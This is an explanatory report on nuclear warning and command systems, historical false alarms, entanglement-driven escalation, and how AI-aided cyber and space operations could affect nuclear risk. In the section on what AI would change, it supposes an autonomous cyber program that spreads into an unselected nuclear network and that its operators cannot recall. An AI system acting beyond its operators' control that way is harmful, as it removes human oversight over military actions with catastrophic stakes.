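# AI in cyber and space operations and the reliability of nuclear warning and command

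## How missile warning and nuclear command work

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the American version has 250 separate systems. These include infrared satellites, early-warning radars, command posts on the ground and in the air, and radio links to bombers, missile silos and submarines. Much of this dates from the Cold War. Since then, Russia and China have developed weapons that can disrupt or destroy satellites, NC3 has begun to move from analog equipment to digital networks that intruders can attack, and AI has started to change the tools on both sides. The fear is that a government unable to tell whether missiles are coming, or unable to reach its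 own forces, will make nuclear decisions sooner and on worse information. The harm an intrusion or a blinded satellite could do depends on how the rest of the system responds in the minutes that follow.

American planners hold NC3 to a requirement they call "always/never." When the president orders a launch, crews must always be able to carry it out; without such an order, no weapon may ever go off. The two demands pull against each other, as Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, point out. A lock that stops an unauthorized launch can also hold up an authorized one. The Pentagon divides the work into five functions:

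- Situation monitoring is the collection and assessment of information on friendly and hostile forces, from sensors, field commanders, secret intelligence and open sources.
- Planning covers the plans for using nuclear weapons and for keeping the forces alive, and their revision as circumstances change.
- Decision-making is the review and consultation that goes on when leaders consider using or moving the weapons.
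- Force direction puts a decision into effect, whether that means executing a strike, stopping one or disabling weapons, and prevents unauthorized use.
- Force management is the assignment, training, deployment and maintenance of the forces.

An incoming missile leaves half an hour or less for monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Planning and force management have to be in place long before it is launched.

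### From launch to decision

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timeline of how the United States would decide whether to launch in response to a Russian attack with land-based missiles. The timeline is a reconstruction by Blair, a former missile launch officer, as the government keeps its procedures secret.

A ballistic missile burns its engines for four to seven minutes, and infrared satellites give the first warning by detecting the heat of the plume about one minute after launch. They immediately send the data to several command posts, including NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces. By minute four, the warning teams there must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten the continent. Medium or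 high confidence triggers a call to the president. Around minute nine, the STRATCOM commander briefs the president for about a minute on the threat, the possible responses and their consequences. Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight only after this briefing starts, between minutes ten and fifteen, and allow the teams to confirm the attack and predict its targets.

The president has until about minute seventeen to decide whether to launch. If the president orders a launch, officers in the Pentagon's war room check the president's identity with a code, write a launch order half the length of a tweet and send it to submarines, silos and bombers. Silo crews verify the order and fire their missiles.

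The table compares Blair's timings with rough equivalents for a missile launched from a submarine near the US coast. The submarine column assumes a flight time of ten to fifteen minutes, a common unclassified estimate, and that staff work at the same pace as in Blair's timeline.

| Step | Land-based missile from Russia | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the plume | minute 1 | minute 1 |
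| Warning teams report their confidence | minute 4 | minute 4 |
| Radars detect the missile | minutes 10–15 | within a few minutes of launch |
| STRATCOM briefs the president | minutes 9–10 | minutes 9–10, close to impact |
| President deliberates | minutes 10–17 | during or after the first impacts |
| Order goes out and crews verify it | minutes 17–22 | after the first impacts |
| Silo-based missiles leave | minutes 22–27 | after the first impacts |
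| First warheads land | minutes 27–30 | minutes 10–15 |

Estimates of how long the president would have to think vary with the starting point. Blair estimates seven minutes at most. A Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority reports that some analysts put it at under ten minutes, including the time to absorb the information and review the options. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, subtracts the time officers need to rule out a false alarm and gets two or three minutes at best.

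A submarine attack would leave people almost no time to respond. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and "only minutes" for a submarine attack. The sensors would cope, since coastal radars would detect a submarine missile sooner after launch than the northern radars detect one from Russia. But Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the US Senate, warned that submarine missiles could destroy a large part of the ground-based sensors and command posts. The United States would then depend on aircraft that had taken off in time. It keeps the E-4B, a flying command center for the president and the defense secretary, and the E-6B, which relays orders to submarines and can send launch commands to missile silos.

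The main technical guard against error is dual phenomenology, which means confirming a warning with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning engine, while radar tracks a solid object, so one natural event or design flaw is unlikely to cause a false warning from both. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. This seems to conflict with Blair's timeline, in which the president is briefed before any radar has confirmed the warning, and with Hays's remark that satellite data alone might be enough to wake the president. The accounts are consistent if the rule limits how much confidence commanders may report but not when the calls begin. Leaders would then start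 deliberating with data from one sensor and receive data from the second while they talk.

### Launching on warning or riding out the attack

Speed is needed particularly for launch on warning, which means launching nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands. This option matters most for missiles in fixed silos, whose positions the opponent knows. The alternative is to absorb the attack and retaliate with the weapons that survive. A state that can do this has a second-strike capability.

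For the United States, that capability rests chiefly on submarines at sea. In Blair's timeline they start firing between minutes 35 and 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed, so they can survive without a decision by minute 17. They do need a working radio link. Saltini and colleagues describe very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten fixed sites, whose one-way broadcasts penetrate seawater to a certain depth, and E-6B aircraft that can take over if an attack destroys centers on the ground. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* observes that waiting gives the president more time and lowers the risk of retaliating against a false alarm, but means accepting the catastrophe of nuclear detonations on American soil.

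Experts define "launch under attack" differently. Hays reserves the term for a launch after the first detonations, whereas Lewis uses it for a launch while the enemy missiles are still in flight, which is the same as launch on warning. The United States does not disclose which course it would take. Hays describes this ambiguity as a deliberate way to keep opponents from planning around a known US response.

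Saltini and colleagues describe the Russian and American systems as vast, decades-old networks that link hundreds of nodes on the ground, in the air and in space under a single decision-maker. Like the United States, Russia pairs infrared early-warning satellites with a ring of ground radars, but it has had few of these satellites, and for part of 2015 it had none working. Soviet engineers added a backup called Perimeter, meant to pass on launch orders if an attack destroyed the leadership. China's baseline system is much simpler and has no Cold War hardware to retrofit, which Saltini and colleagues think lets China adopt new technology quickly. For decades China planned to ride out an attack and retaliate afterward. It has since built warning radars and satellites, and US defense officials believe it is moving toward launch on warning. Russia and China publish far less than the United States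 does, so most of the detailed evidence on failures is American.

### Four kinds of failure

In a false alarm, the warning system reports an attack that is not happening. In a missed attack, missiles are on their way but the system reports nothing. Loss of warning means that sensors or their links have stopped sending data and the operators know it. Loss of contact means that leaders can no longer reach their forces. Operators who lose warning have reason to suspect that someone disabled the system, whereas a missed attack raises no alarm.

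Most alarms are false, and designers accept many false alarms because a detector sensitive enough to miss no missile will also report things that are not missiles. According to Hart and Goldwater, the satellites recognize a launch by comparing its infrared signature with those of earlier missiles, and natural events in the atmosphere and on the ground produce similar signatures. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the US command posts held 3,703 routine conferences, nearly seven a day, to deal with such signals or with adjustments to the sensors. They held another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America.

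The two levels above these were a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers, and a missile attack conference, which brought in the president. In those eighteen months, four cases led to a threat assessment conference. No case had ever led to a missile attack conference. One of the four was a spent rocket body falling out of orbit, which a radar mistook for a launch. Another was a real Soviet training launch, and the other two originated in NORAD's own computers.

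On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed hundreds of Soviet missiles on their way, and alarms sounded at several US defense sites, according to UPI (2019). Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that operators had seen false warnings before, but this one had the signatures of an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles. Data from a training tape, designed to be convincing, had entered the live warning system. Kimball (2019) reports that bomber and missile forces went on alert and an emergency command aircraft took off. Officers caught the mistake by checking with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no launches. NORAD then spent four months on tests and analysis to establish the cause.

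A failing chip in NORAD's communications equipment caused the false alarm of June 3, 1980. To make sure that its lines to the other command posts stayed open, NORAD constantly sent them a filler message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The display at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, more. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off.

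Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any sequence expected in an attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. NORAD had no display of the data it was sending out. Three days later, engineers looking for the fault reproduced it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, later put the price of the chip at 46 cents and the cost of fixing the chip, the test procedures and the facilities at over $16 million.

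Sources disagree about which of the two false alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. He received a telephone call reporting a Soviet attack and learned that it was false just before calling Carter. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980. In Kimball's version, the computers reported 2,200 missiles, a figure that could appear if some of the digits in a row of zeros changed to 2s, so the later date seems to fit better.

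Officials disagreed about how dangerous the incidents had been. Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war. Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured Carter, in a memo that Time later reported, that nobody would take an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer data. GAO's witness told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." The senators and Brown were talking about a launch, while GAO was talking about the alert measures that come before one. Aircrews had started their engines, which supports GAO on that narrower point. More important for this report, both faults arose downstream of the sensors, in the machines that combine and forward the data. Dual phenomenology gives no automatic protection there, and the second kind of sensor helped only because people checked its data.

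On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket plumes and reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because he distrusted the new equipment and reasoned that a real first strike would not consist of only five missiles. Ground radars later detected no missiles.

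On January 25, 1995, by contrast, Russian radar detected a real rocket. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights, and its flight resembled that of a submarine-launched missile. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, and aides activated his nuclear briefcase. It happened because Norway's advance notice of the launch never reached the radar crews. Further tracking showed the rocket heading away from Russia.

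No nuclear missile attack has ever taken place, so the evidence on missed attacks consists of known gaps in warning. Blair thought that stealthy cruise missiles launched from Russian submarines off the US coast would probably escape detection until they reached their targets. Hays notes that the United States left itself more exposed to missiles from the south when it shut down radars in Texas and Georgia. Controllers did well at recognizing bad data during the 1980 alarms, but Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first.

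Strategic Air Command headquarters was cut off from warning on November 24, 1961, when its lines to NORAD and to the warning radar at Thule, Greenland, failed at the same moment. The lines were supposed to run by independent routes, so officers took the silence for a possible attack and readied the bombers. The alert lasted until the crew of a B-52 near Thule reported that the base was intact. Every line had passed through one relay station in Colorado, where equipment had failed. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one shared cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. The filler message that led to a false alarm in 1980 was a precaution against a line going dead unnoticed.

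On October 23, 2010, underground launch centers at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost routine communication with fifty Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the US land-based force, for most of an hour. Because of a hardware fault, one launch center's computer sent signals at the wrong times, which disrupted traffic between the other centers and the silos. Crews noticed at once because the missiles' status reports stopped making sense, and they restored contact by taking launch centers off the network in turn. The Air Force maintained that an airborne crew could still have launched the missiles, and because of that backup the peacetime failure remained a maintenance problem.

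### Three routes to nuclear use, and where AI enters

Each of these failures could contribute to nuclear use through deliberate escalation, inadvertent escalation or accidental use. Deliberate escalation means raising the level of a conflict on purpose, to gain an advantage or avoid defeat. A state that is losing a conventional war, for example, might attack warning satellites to frighten its opponent. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts intentionally but crosses its opponent's threshold without expecting to. The main argument that this is a danger rests on entanglement, the sharing of systems between nuclear and conventional missions. Most American NC3 systems serve both, so an attacker who wants only to hamper a conventional campaign may damage nuclear warning too. Accidental use results from a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorized act. A launch in response to the 1979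 training tape would have been accidental use. These routes can combine in a crisis, for instance when a deliberate attack on a shared satellite leaves the victim with one kind of sensor, which then produces a false alarm.

Cortino and Murphy warn that attackers could use AI to corrupt orders or sensor data, and that AI-enabled cyberattacks on parts of NC3 could be mistaken for the start of a larger attack and possibly blamed on the wrong state. Defenders can use machine learning to spot anomalies in networks and predict equipment failures, and Saltini and colleagues think it could help reroute messages while a network is under attack. The warning chain already uses simple forms of AI. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, report that early-warning systems rely on rule-based programs to identify a launch and its trajectory before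 human operators validate the result, and that a NORAD system called Pathfinder combines reports from more than 300 sensors into one picture. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3. The two accounts probably differ over what counts as AI and where NC3 ends. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, worries at least as much about systems just outside NC3, such as intelligence and surveillance networks, because leaders may act on their output without knowing that AI had shaped it.

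## The case that attacks on shared systems could lead to nuclear war

James Acton, who co-directs the Nuclear Policy Program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has developed the entanglement argument furthest. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018) describes a conventional war between the United States and either China or Russia in which each side attacks the other's shared satellites, radars and communication links. The victim cannot tell whether the attacker is trying to win the conventional war or preparing for a nuclear strike, and has reasons to act before finding out.

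Barry Posen made a related argument about NATO and the Soviet Union in a 1991 book. Acton writes that conventional weapons can now reach command systems in orbit or far from the fighting. He also argues that the United States could be the one to escalate, even though it has little fear of losing its whole arsenal.

### Systems with two jobs

*Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) surveys the systems that the United States, Russia and China each use for both nuclear and non-nuclear purposes. The United States openly acknowledges that its early-warning satellites and radars can also trigger defenses against conventional ballistic missiles. Russia's warning radars track objects in space as well as missiles. China publishes little, but some of its missile bases run both nuclear and conventional brigades, so the command systems for the two may be close together.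 China's DF-26, a missile that can reach Guam, reportedly carries either nuclear or conventional warheads, so any strike on its launchers would also reduce China's nuclear force.

Budget cuts have made each shared system more important. Acton (2019) writes in *For Better or for Worse* that budget cuts after the Cold War left American nuclear command with fewer backups. Too little information is public to judge whether the same happened in Russia or China.

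The argument depends on there being shared systems whose loss would change how leaders judge their nuclear position. American warning satellites are one example, since dual phenomenology depends on them. For China, one of the clearest examples is its very-low-frequency transmitters on shore. Talmadge (2021), a political scientist, points out in *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship*, testimony to a congressional commission, that China uses the same transmitters to reach its attack submarines and its ballistic-missile submarines. The US Navy would want to silence them in a conventional naval campaign, which would also cut Beijing off from its sea-based nuclear force. Talmadge adds that China may already regard its ballistic-missile submarines as few and vulnerable, in which case losing contact with them might not alarm it much.

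### Why a conventional campaign would hit them

Blinding American warning satellites would help Chinese or Russian regional missiles get past missile defenses. The United States might bomb Russian warning radars to protect its own satellites, since a radar that tracks satellites can help aim a weapon at them. Acton calls these "incidental attacks" because the attacker wants the conventional effect and damages nuclear warning as a side effect.

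New weapons add to the incentive to attack shared systems. Long-range hypersonic gliders are largely invisible to the ground radars that watch for ballistic missiles, and infrared satellites are probably the best existing means of detecting their launch. If the United States fields conventional gliders, Acton expects Russian warning satellites, and possibly Chinese ones, to gain a role in conventional war that they may never have had. American planners would then have a reason to attack them. Geography can have a similar effect. NATO keeps few troops in the Baltic states and relies on reinforcements to defend them, so in a war there the United States would probably strike command systems deep inside Russia to buy time. Stationing more troops in the Baltics would reduce the pressure to strike, but Moscow would take it as a provocation.

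This part of the argument has good support, because militaries write and talk about such attacks. Acton finds such attacks in the conventional doctrines that China, Russia and the United States are developing. Foreign Policy's *Is the U.S. Ready for War with China?* (2025) describes a defense of Taiwan modeled on Pentagon doctrine, in which the opening strikes hit more than 8,500 locations while cyberattacks paralyze China's leadership. The Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* says the US military fully expects to attack enemy communications but plans without accounting for the escalation that could follow. However, a government that took the danger seriously could change its doctrine to exclude some of these targets.

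### Three reasons to act early

Acton distinguishes three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear use. They start from different fears and do not all apply to the same countries.

The first is misinterpreted warning. Suppose China disables American warning satellites so that its regional missiles can reach US bases. The same satellites support US homeland missile defenses, which are meant to stop only a limited nuclear attack, so officials in Washington could conclude that China is planning one. They could misread an attack on the satellites this way even without fearing for the survival of their own arsenal, as long as they thought Beijing or Moscow capable of using a few nuclear weapons.

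American policy makes this mechanism somewhat more plausible. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on command and warning systems. According to The Diplomat's *Space-Based Nuclear Command and Control and the ‘Non-Nuclear Strategic Attack’* (2020), a US official named Ford wanted potential adversaries to understand the American position "with crystalline clarity." In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2018), Acton concedes that the threat would make some sense if these systems had only a nuclear purpose, since an enemy would then attack them only to prepare a nuclear strike. But many of them also have a non-nuclear purpose, so an attack on them would not necessarily mean that a nuclear strike was coming. Acton also thinks the threat is so disproportionate that opponents may dismiss it as bluster. It would then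 fail to deter the attack but might still influence the American response.

The second mechanism, the damage-limitation window, can cause escalation even if no one believes that a nuclear attack is imminent. The United States plans to reduce the harm it would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before launch and intercepting the rest. It needs excellent sensors and communications to find mobile missiles. If an opponent were destroying those systems in a conventional war, American leaders might worry that they would be unable to limit the damage by the time the war turned nuclear. They might then strike anti-satellite weapons deep in the opponent's territory, or issue nuclear threats, before they lost that ability.

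In a preface added after publication, Acton clarified that he does not think damage limitation would work against Russia or China. Leaders might not fully understand how unlikely it is to succeed, and might be reluctant to give up the option in a large war. The mechanism therefore depends on what presidents believe about their own forces, and there is little public evidence about those beliefs. It fits the United States best, because the US government acknowledges the plans. Outside analysts attribute a similar concept to Russia, and some think India is moving toward one.

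Crisis instability, the third mechanism, is pressure to use nuclear weapons before losing them. It applies mainly to states that doubt their second-strike capability. China and Russia both worry that the United States could disarm them with conventional weapons, then use missile defenses to intercept the few missiles left. Acton and colleagues expect Russia to respond first by dispersing mobile missiles, putting bombers on alert or making nuclear threats. If the United States attacked Russia's warning satellites, Moscow might start the launch sequence for its land-based missiles so that it could fire them at very short notice if its radars were destroyed or detected an incoming nuclear strike. In an extreme case, it might use a few nuclear weapons to frighten Washington into stopping.

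Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, gives the most detailed version of this argument for China. In this scenario, American forces fighting for Taiwan would sink the attack submarines that escort China's missile submarines, destroy radars and air defenses that also protect nuclear forces, and hit missile bases where conventional and nuclear brigades may share roads and depots. Each loss alone might not alarm Beijing, but together they could resemble a counterforce attack. Chinese leaders would have poor information for judging this because the United States would be trying to blind them. Talmadge argues that limited nuclear use might then look like China's "least-bad response." China might, for instance, use nuclear weapons to destroy the air bases from which the attacks came, or detonate one over empty sea as a signal.

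Talmadge's historical evidence is the 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union. Chinese troops started a skirmish, and China's leaders at first dismissed Soviet nuclear threats. After learning that Moscow had discussed nuclear attack plans with other governments, they believed on three occasions that a strike was imminent, and once suspected that an airplane bringing Soviet negotiators carried nuclear weapons. They put their primitive missiles on alert. According to Talmadge, archives later showed that Moscow had never intended to carry out the threat.

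Leveringhaus (2017), in *Article Review 85*, praises Talmadge's military analysis but finds her evidence about Chinese leaders' beliefs thin. Talmadge says that everything depends on what those leaders would think, yet her sources are mostly scholars and former officers. The 1969 case dates from the Cultural Revolution, when relations with Moscow had collapsed, and historians have not fully explored the archives on either side. Leveringhaus also notes Talmadge's finding that a conventional campaign would be unlikely to threaten China's intercontinental missiles directly, because they are far inland. A crisis would then become unstable only if Chinese leaders were more frightened than the damage to their forces warranted. That has happened before, but a single disputed case is weak evidence for a general pattern.

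### When spying looks like an attack

Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, adds that a defender who finds foreign code in a network may need longer to establish its purpose than a crisis allows, a problem that bombs and missiles do not pose. The code may be meant for espionage, which copies data and leaves the network working, or for an attack, which corrupts data or makes them unavailable. Even if analysts quickly prove that the code can only collect information, destructive code could enter through the same weakness until they find and repair it.

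Finding an intruder in its nuclear command network would also alarm a state in itself. The state would know that at least one defense had failed, whereas a state photographed from orbit seldom learns whether its camouflage worked. It might also suspect that the stolen data would guide an attack on its missiles. Yet both sides have a defensive motive to spy in a crisis, because each wants to know whether the other is preparing to launch. China or Russia might read American spying as an attempt to disarm them, which leads to crisis instability. The United States would more likely fear that the intruder was preparing to use nuclear weapons, as in misinterpreted warning.

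*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) looks at the same ambiguity in relations between the United States and China. Militaries break into networks long before a war to prepare for later attacks, and these intrusions are hard to distinguish from espionage. The article weighs the fear that an intrusion could provoke a forceful response against research that finds little evidence that cyber operations affect conflicts between states. It compares leaders' views and cyber forces' practices in both countries, and concludes only that the risk of inadvertent escalation in a crisis "cannot be dismissed."

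Two of Acton's other routes do not require a country to target its opponent's nuclear systems. In the first, code aimed at a conventional network might spread into a nuclear one. Attackers can seldom test for this beforehand because they know only part of the target network. In the second, the defender might blame the wrong country for an intrusion. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to break into American nuclear networks, and in a crisis with one of them, the United States might assume that the intruder was its current opponent. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered an intrusion into military networks and assumed that Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers in Canada, Israel and the United States.

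A state can mistake an ordinary malfunction for a cyberattack if it thinks its enemy is skilled enough to hide one. Operators who would otherwise be blamed for the breakdown have a motive to encourage this interpretation. Even in peacetime, NORAD took days to trace its false missile warnings of 1980 to a faulty computer chip.

Experts disagree about how vulnerable the most protected networks are. Three Russian experts, one of them a former general in the missile forces, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2017) that strategic command systems are isolated and very probably not vulnerable to cyberattack. They considered the radio links to warning satellites more exposed and feared that interference with those links could start an unintended war. Another Russian scholar, Sergey Rogov, has called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new threats because they might paralyze the whole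 command system. Acton thinks a cyberattack could at best act as a "pause button" that delays retaliation, and he expects real weapons to achieve less.

Even in peacetime and without an actual attack, fear of hacked controls could lead a government to remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorized launches. The government might also pre-delegate launch authority, allowing subordinates to use nuclear weapons if they lose contact with leaders. A local communications failure could then lead an officer to launch by mistake. The United States no longer pre-delegates this authority, according to Acton.

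### What AI would change

The argument so far does not depend on AI. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Chernavskikh and Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) consider the use of AI in conventional forces rather than in nuclear systems, and expect it to amplify the existing risks of entanglement. In their example, a state uses AI for a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear weapons, and the targeted state responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

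Much of AI's effect would come from making both sides more confident that an operation will succeed. Commanders would then have more reason to order it, and the other side would have more reason to fear it. This could happen even if the tools don't improve the odds of success. SIPRI describes current military AI as brittle, opaque and open to manipulation, so an attacker might well be overconfident that an operation will stay within limits.

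Militaries also use AI decision-support systems to organize data, forecast events and recommend actions. These systems speed up campaigns, which leaves leaders less time to deliberate. This makes Acton's problem of attribution worse, because investigators become more accurate the longer they work. Better software does not necessarily make up for the lost time. SIPRI distinguishes puzzles, such as where a missile will land, from mysteries, such as what an opponent intends. AI is good at puzzles but weak at mysteries, and the victim of an attack on a shared satellite mostly needs to know what the attacker intended. Under time pressure, officers may accept the system's answer without checking it.

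The size of a country's arsenal matters mainly for crisis instability. AI can combine images, signals and stolen data to locate mobile missiles and submarines, which would make a counterforce attack look more feasible. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to stay secure in the near term, because an attacker would still have to destroy hardened and scattered targets. Smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. SIPRI thinks China is probably building up its nuclear forces partly because it worries about America's advanced conventional weapons. The build-up would make China's forces harder to disarm, which could over time weaken this part of Acton's case.

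Attacks could also reach more systems by accident, although this argument is mostly inference. Acton's point about spreading code concerns ordinary malware, whose creators choose the target. SIPRI observes that militaries value autonomy in cyberwarfare, where operators may lose contact with their tools. An autonomous program that moved through connected networks on its own could enter a nuclear system that no human had selected, and its operators might be unable to recall it.

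### Doctrines that lower the threshold

A frightened state's decision to use nuclear weapons depends partly on rules it has set for itself. Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, finds that several governments have widened the circumstances in which their rules allow nuclear use, just as the ways to attack those governments have multiplied.

Russia's principles of nuclear deterrence allow nuclear use in response to enemy action against critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation. This condition closely matches the entanglement argument. The attack need not be nuclear, and the attacker's purpose is irrelevant. A November 2024 revision extended the principles to aggression by a non-nuclear state with the support of a nuclear one, put more weight on attacks from air and space, and explicitly included drones. The conditions permit a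 nuclear response but don't require one, and Russia has not used nuclear weapons in response to Ukraine's strikes on its bombers and warning radars.

North Korea's law of September 2022 goes further. Wan describes it as a pre-emptive doctrine that extends to non-nuclear states acting "in collusion" with a nuclear one. The law permits nuclear use if an attack on the leadership or the nuclear command, even a conventional one, appears imminent, and it orders an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. Much of the argument about shared sensors does not apply to North Korea because it has no warning satellites. But if North Korea applies the law as written, a cyberattack meant only to disrupt its military communications could meet the condition for a nuclear launch.

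The United States and Pakistan rely on vague language to describe the purpose of their nuclear forces. American forces exist to deter "all forms of strategic attack," and Pakistan speaks of countering the "full-spectrum" of threats. Wan objects that new technology keeps expanding what such phrases might cover.

The argument applies least well to China, which has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances," as quoted in the Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026). In *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), Cunningham and Fravel reviewed Chinese-language sources, interviewed Chinese strategists, and found deep doubt that anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun. That doubt should restrain leaders from even limited use. Talmadge, however, points out that some Chinese officers have publicly suggested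 exceptions for conventional attacks that threaten the arsenal or the regime, and argues that peacetime assurances may not survive a war. China's apparent move toward launch on warning could also matter more than the pledge, because a state that plans to launch on warning depends on its radars more than one that plans to ride out an attack.

### A war over Taiwan, seen from both capitals

Suppose China and the United States are already fighting a conventional war over Taiwan, and China carries out the attack in SIPRI's example against the ground network of America's early-warning satellites.

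| Event | In Beijing | In Washington |
|---|---|---|
| AI-aided cyberattack degrades US satellite warning | A limited, reversible step to get regional missiles past US defenses | One of the two kinds of warning sensor has become unreliable during a war |
| The same code appears in a network that carries nuclear orders | Nobody knows that it has spread | Someone seems to be blinding and isolating US nuclear forces |
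| US forces hit missile bases, air defenses and a naval transmitter | Warning, protection and contact with submarines are failing together | The conventional campaign is going to plan |
| China disperses its mobile nuclear missiles | A precaution against a disarming strike | Possible preparation for a launch |
| The US strikes anti-satellite weapons deep inside China and warns against nuclear use | The attack has reached the region where the intercontinental missiles are | A way to save the remaining satellites and deter Beijing |

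By the second row, events could cause misinterpreted warning in Washington. Crisis instability builds in Beijing from the third row on, and the damage-limitation window would lead Washington to order the strikes in the last row. By the end, each government has evidence that the other is preparing for nuclear war, and some of that evidence comes from steps the other considered limited or defensive.

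The sequence could stop at several points. American radars would still be working and would detect no missiles. Submarines at sea would allow the president to wait. Beijing could tell Washington that it had attacked the satellites only because of their conventional role, though it would have to admit the attack and hope that Washington believed it. Chinese leaders might trust their inland missiles to survive. In a war, these safeguards would not be fully independent, because a government that has misread one event will interpret the next with more suspicion. This makes them more likely to fail together than if they were independent.

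Even people who make this case do not expect a nuclear war in any given year. Talmadge called the risk of Chinese nuclear use "still very low in absolute terms," though growing. *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, an article in the journal International Security that examined some of the same mechanisms, rates the risk of inadvertent escalation as extremely low. In a forecasting exercise by the Open Nuclear Network and the Swift Centre (2026), experts put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030 at 1.3 percent, rising to 3.4 percent if the United States places nuclear weapons in the region. These estimates cover every route to nuclear war, including deliberate escalation, so the chance of one caused by attacks on shared systems must be smaller.

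## The case that cyber and space attacks rarely escalate

Governments have hacked one another for more than thirty years, and no cyberattack has started a war between states. Many political scientists who study this record think the fear of escalation is exaggerated. They argue that hacking does little lasting damage and that people are slower to respond with force to a cyberattack than to a bombing.

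### Why hacking makes a poor weapon

*The Myth of Cyberwar* (Gartzke, 2013) argues that writers who warn of cyberwar tend to focus on what an attacker could do and overlook what it would gain. States use force to punish an opponent or to take something from it, and both require lasting harm. Engineers can usually restore a power grid or a telephone network quickly and at modest cost. Gartzke calls such damage a "soft kill," which is useful only if conventional forces exploit it before the victim recovers.

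He illustrates the point with Pearl Harbor. Suppose Japan's planes had carried bombs that disabled American ships for only a few days or weeks. Japan would have brought the United States into the war without weakening it, so the raid would have made sense only as the opening of an invasion. By the same reasoning, a state that does not intend to fight has little to gain from a cyberattack.

Cyber weapons also make poor threats. The United States could reveal its stealth aircraft because opponents had no quick way to counter them. By contrast, a government that proves it can shut down an opponent's radio network alerts the opponent to a flaw it can find and fix.

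Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, add that the right weapon may not exist in a crisis. Attackers first need access, and the most important networks are often disconnected from the internet and run custom software. Code aimed at one well-protected system may also do nothing to another, whereas the same bomb can destroy a hangar or a factory. Stuxnet, the code that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, spread to computers around the world but destroyed equipment only at the Natanz plant. Cyber weapons also go out of date as defenders repair their systems. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its capabilities rarely lasted six months. Borghard and Lonergan expect both sides to need pauses to rebuild after each exchange, which would give leaders time to calm down and consider alternatives.

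Even successful retaliation might do too little harm to provoke another round. In 2015 hackers cut off power to 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, and nobody is reported to have died. As an example of a much larger outage, Borghard and Lonergan use Hurricane Sandy, which left more than 8.5 million people without power in 2012, many of them for weeks. About fifty people died because of the outage, far fewer than even a limited bombing campaign could kill. Governments also hesitate to attack a network they are spying on, because the attack would probably expose their access and end it.

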